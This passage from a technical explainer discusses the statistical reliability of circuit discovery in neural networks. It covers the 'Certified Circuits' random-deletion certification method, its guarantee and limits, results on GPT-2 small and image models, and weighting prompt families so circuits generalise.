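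An edge that survives all 25 pruning settings does not depend on a particular threshold. However, each graph comes from a single prompt, so the edge may be missing from the next prompt's graph. CIRCUS is based on stability selection, a statistical method that repeats a selection on subsamples of the data. Applying stability selection to resampled prompts would address sampling noise more directly.

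### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do repeat the search on subsamples, and they derive a guarantee from the results. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Delete each prompt at random with probability p, and run the search on the prompts that remain.
2. Repeat this many times (they use 1,000) and count how often each edge enters the circuit.
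3. Test whether the edge's true probability of inclusion exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.90. If it does, certify the edge as part of the circuit.
4. If the probability of exclusion exceeds τ instead, certify the edge as outside the circuit. In all other cases, abstain.

The final circuit contains only the edges certified as part of it. The method uses a separate, earlier round of searches to choose which of the two claims to test for each edge, so it doesn't test a claim on the same counts used to choose it.

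Testing thousands of edges at once also lets errors accumulate. With an error rate of 0.1 percent per edge, a search over the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small could wrongly certify about 32 of them. Anani and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of edges. For τ = 0.90, an edge must then appear in roughly 950 of the 1,000 searches. As with the bootstrap, storing each prompt's scores avoids most of the extra computation. On an image model, 1,000 searches took about 2.4 times as long as one.

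The guarantee covers up to r changes to the set of prompts, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one prompt:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

This holds because a random draw deletes all r changed prompts with probability p^r. When it does, the search uses only unchanged prompts, so the changes have no effect. They can therefore shift an edge's probability of inclusion by at most 1 − p^r. With τ = 0.90 and p = 0.95, the formula gives r = 9. Nine changes can lower the probability by at most 0.37, so an edge that started above 0.90 stays above 0.53, and most searches would still select it.

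The proof therefore guarantees, with 99.9 percent confidence, that most random-deletion searches would still make the same decision about each certified edge after up to r changes. Anani and colleagues claim more than they prove when they say that the certified circuit remains unchanged. In the example, an edge whose probability drops to 0.53 no longer meets the threshold of 0.90, so a second certification on the changed prompts might have to abstain on that edge. The guarantee does rule out a second certification that excludes an edge the first one included.

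No choice of settings extends this guarantee to an entirely new sample. If all N prompts change, the guarantee requires p^N to be at least 0.5. Since p^N is the probability that a draw contains no prompts, the search would have to run without any data at least half the time.

### Results for certified circuits

Anani and colleagues tested the method on three image models (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16) and on GPT-2 small. For GPT-2 small, they used EAP-IG as the underlying search, with 100 discovery prompts for each of three tasks. They evaluated the circuits on 100 ordinary prompts and 100 with distracting clauses. The table gives each circuit's size as a share of the model's edges.

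| Task | Test prompts | r | EAP-IG: edges | Certified: edges | EAP-IG: accuracy | Certified: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Ordinary | 9 | 30% | 12.9% | 100% | 100% |
| IOI, longer prompts | Ordinary | 42 | 20% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Greater-Than | Ordinary | 50 | 4% | 1.0% | 100% | 100% |
| IOI | Distracting | 8 | 80% | 48.7% | 99% | 100% |
| IOI, longer prompts | Distracting | 42 | 30% | 29.7% | 85% | 91% |
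| Greater-Than | Distracting | 59 | 4% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |

The certified circuits were smaller and at least as accurate. But Anani and colleagues chose the circuit size, τ and p that gave the best accuracy on each set of test prompts. Their selection used the prompts with distractions, so this is not a clean test on a withheld problem family. On the longer IOI prompts with distractions, the full model was right only 79 percent of the time, so a circuit with 91 percent accuracy overstates the model's ability.

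The large values of r also required deleting 95 to 99 percent of the prompts, which left an average of about five prompts per search at 95 percent and one at 99 percent. At 99 percent, about 37 percent of draws would contain no prompts. If the search returned no edges for an empty draw, no edge could appear in more than about 63 percent of searches, which is below the threshold. If the researcher redrew until at least one prompt remained, the formula for r would no longer apply. A larger set of discovery prompts would avoid this problem. With 1,000 images per class, ResNet-101 circuits certified for 59 changes were more accurate than uncertified ones.

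The direct measurements of structural stability come from image models. Repeating the certification 40 times with new random deletions gave an average Jaccard index of 0.97, but each repetition started from the same images. Anani and colleagues also searched for the circuits again on different kinds of images, such as objects in unusual settings. The certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than uncertified ones did. A comparable test in a language model would involve drawing new prompts and repeating the certification.

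### Stable on one family, wrong for another

Even a certified circuit may fail on a problem family that was not used to find it. Suppose an edge carries numbers out of a sentence and has no effect in bare equations. Every search on equations will leave it out, and the certification procedure may even certify it as outside the circuit. That is correct for equations, but the edge may be essential for word problems.

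In an example from Wu and colleagues, a circuit found on one agreement prompt reversed the model's preference on another. The first prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", the second was "The teachers the parent", and their circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model preferred verbs that fit the intended plural pattern by 0.12 in probability, and the prompt's own circuit preferred them by 0.07. With the first prompt's circuit, the preference was −0.22. More searches on prompts like the first would have made its circuit more reliable, but they would not have revealed this failure.

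The discovery prompts therefore have to include several families, and the largest family should not dominate the average. Suppose the researcher has 800 equations and 50 prompts from each of the other four families. An edge that scores 0.12 on equations and zero elsewhere averages 0.096 over all the prompts, just above the cutoff of 0.095. If each family counts equally, the average drops to 0.024. With the same change, the average for an edge that scores 0.15 on the other four families and zero on equations rises from 0.03 to 0.12.

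To give the families equal weight, the researcher can:

1. Draw the same number of prompts from each family in every repetition, or average the scores within each family first and then across families.
2. Divide each family's scores by the full model's effect on that family, so that a family with large logit differences doesn't count for more.
3. Search each family separately as well, and record how often each edge appears in each one.

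Separate frequencies matter because a pooled frequency can hide which families an edge is selected on. If the researcher runs 20 searches on each of the five families, an edge that appears in every dialogue search and nowhere else has a pooled frequency of 20 percent, and so does an edge that appears in a fifth of the searches on every family. A 50 percent consensus threshold drops both, although the first is completely reliable for dialogue. It may be better to report a core of edges that reach 90 percent in every family, plus a separate list for each family. However, requiring agreement across every family may be too strict, because in the Pythia copying study, edges selected in at least three of five word-frequency conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy in the larger models.

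Random deletion also needs adjusting because it can remove whole families. With 20 prompts from each of five families and a deletion rate of 95 percent, a given family is missing from 36 percent of draws, and only 11 percent of draws contain all five. An edge that enters the circuit only when dialogue is present would appear in at most 64 percent of searches, so the procedure would never certify it at a threshold of 0.90. Keeping a fixed number of prompts from each family would solve this, but the formula for r assumes independent deletions and would have to be rederived. The simpler option is to certify each family separately and then test the combined circuit on the family left out.
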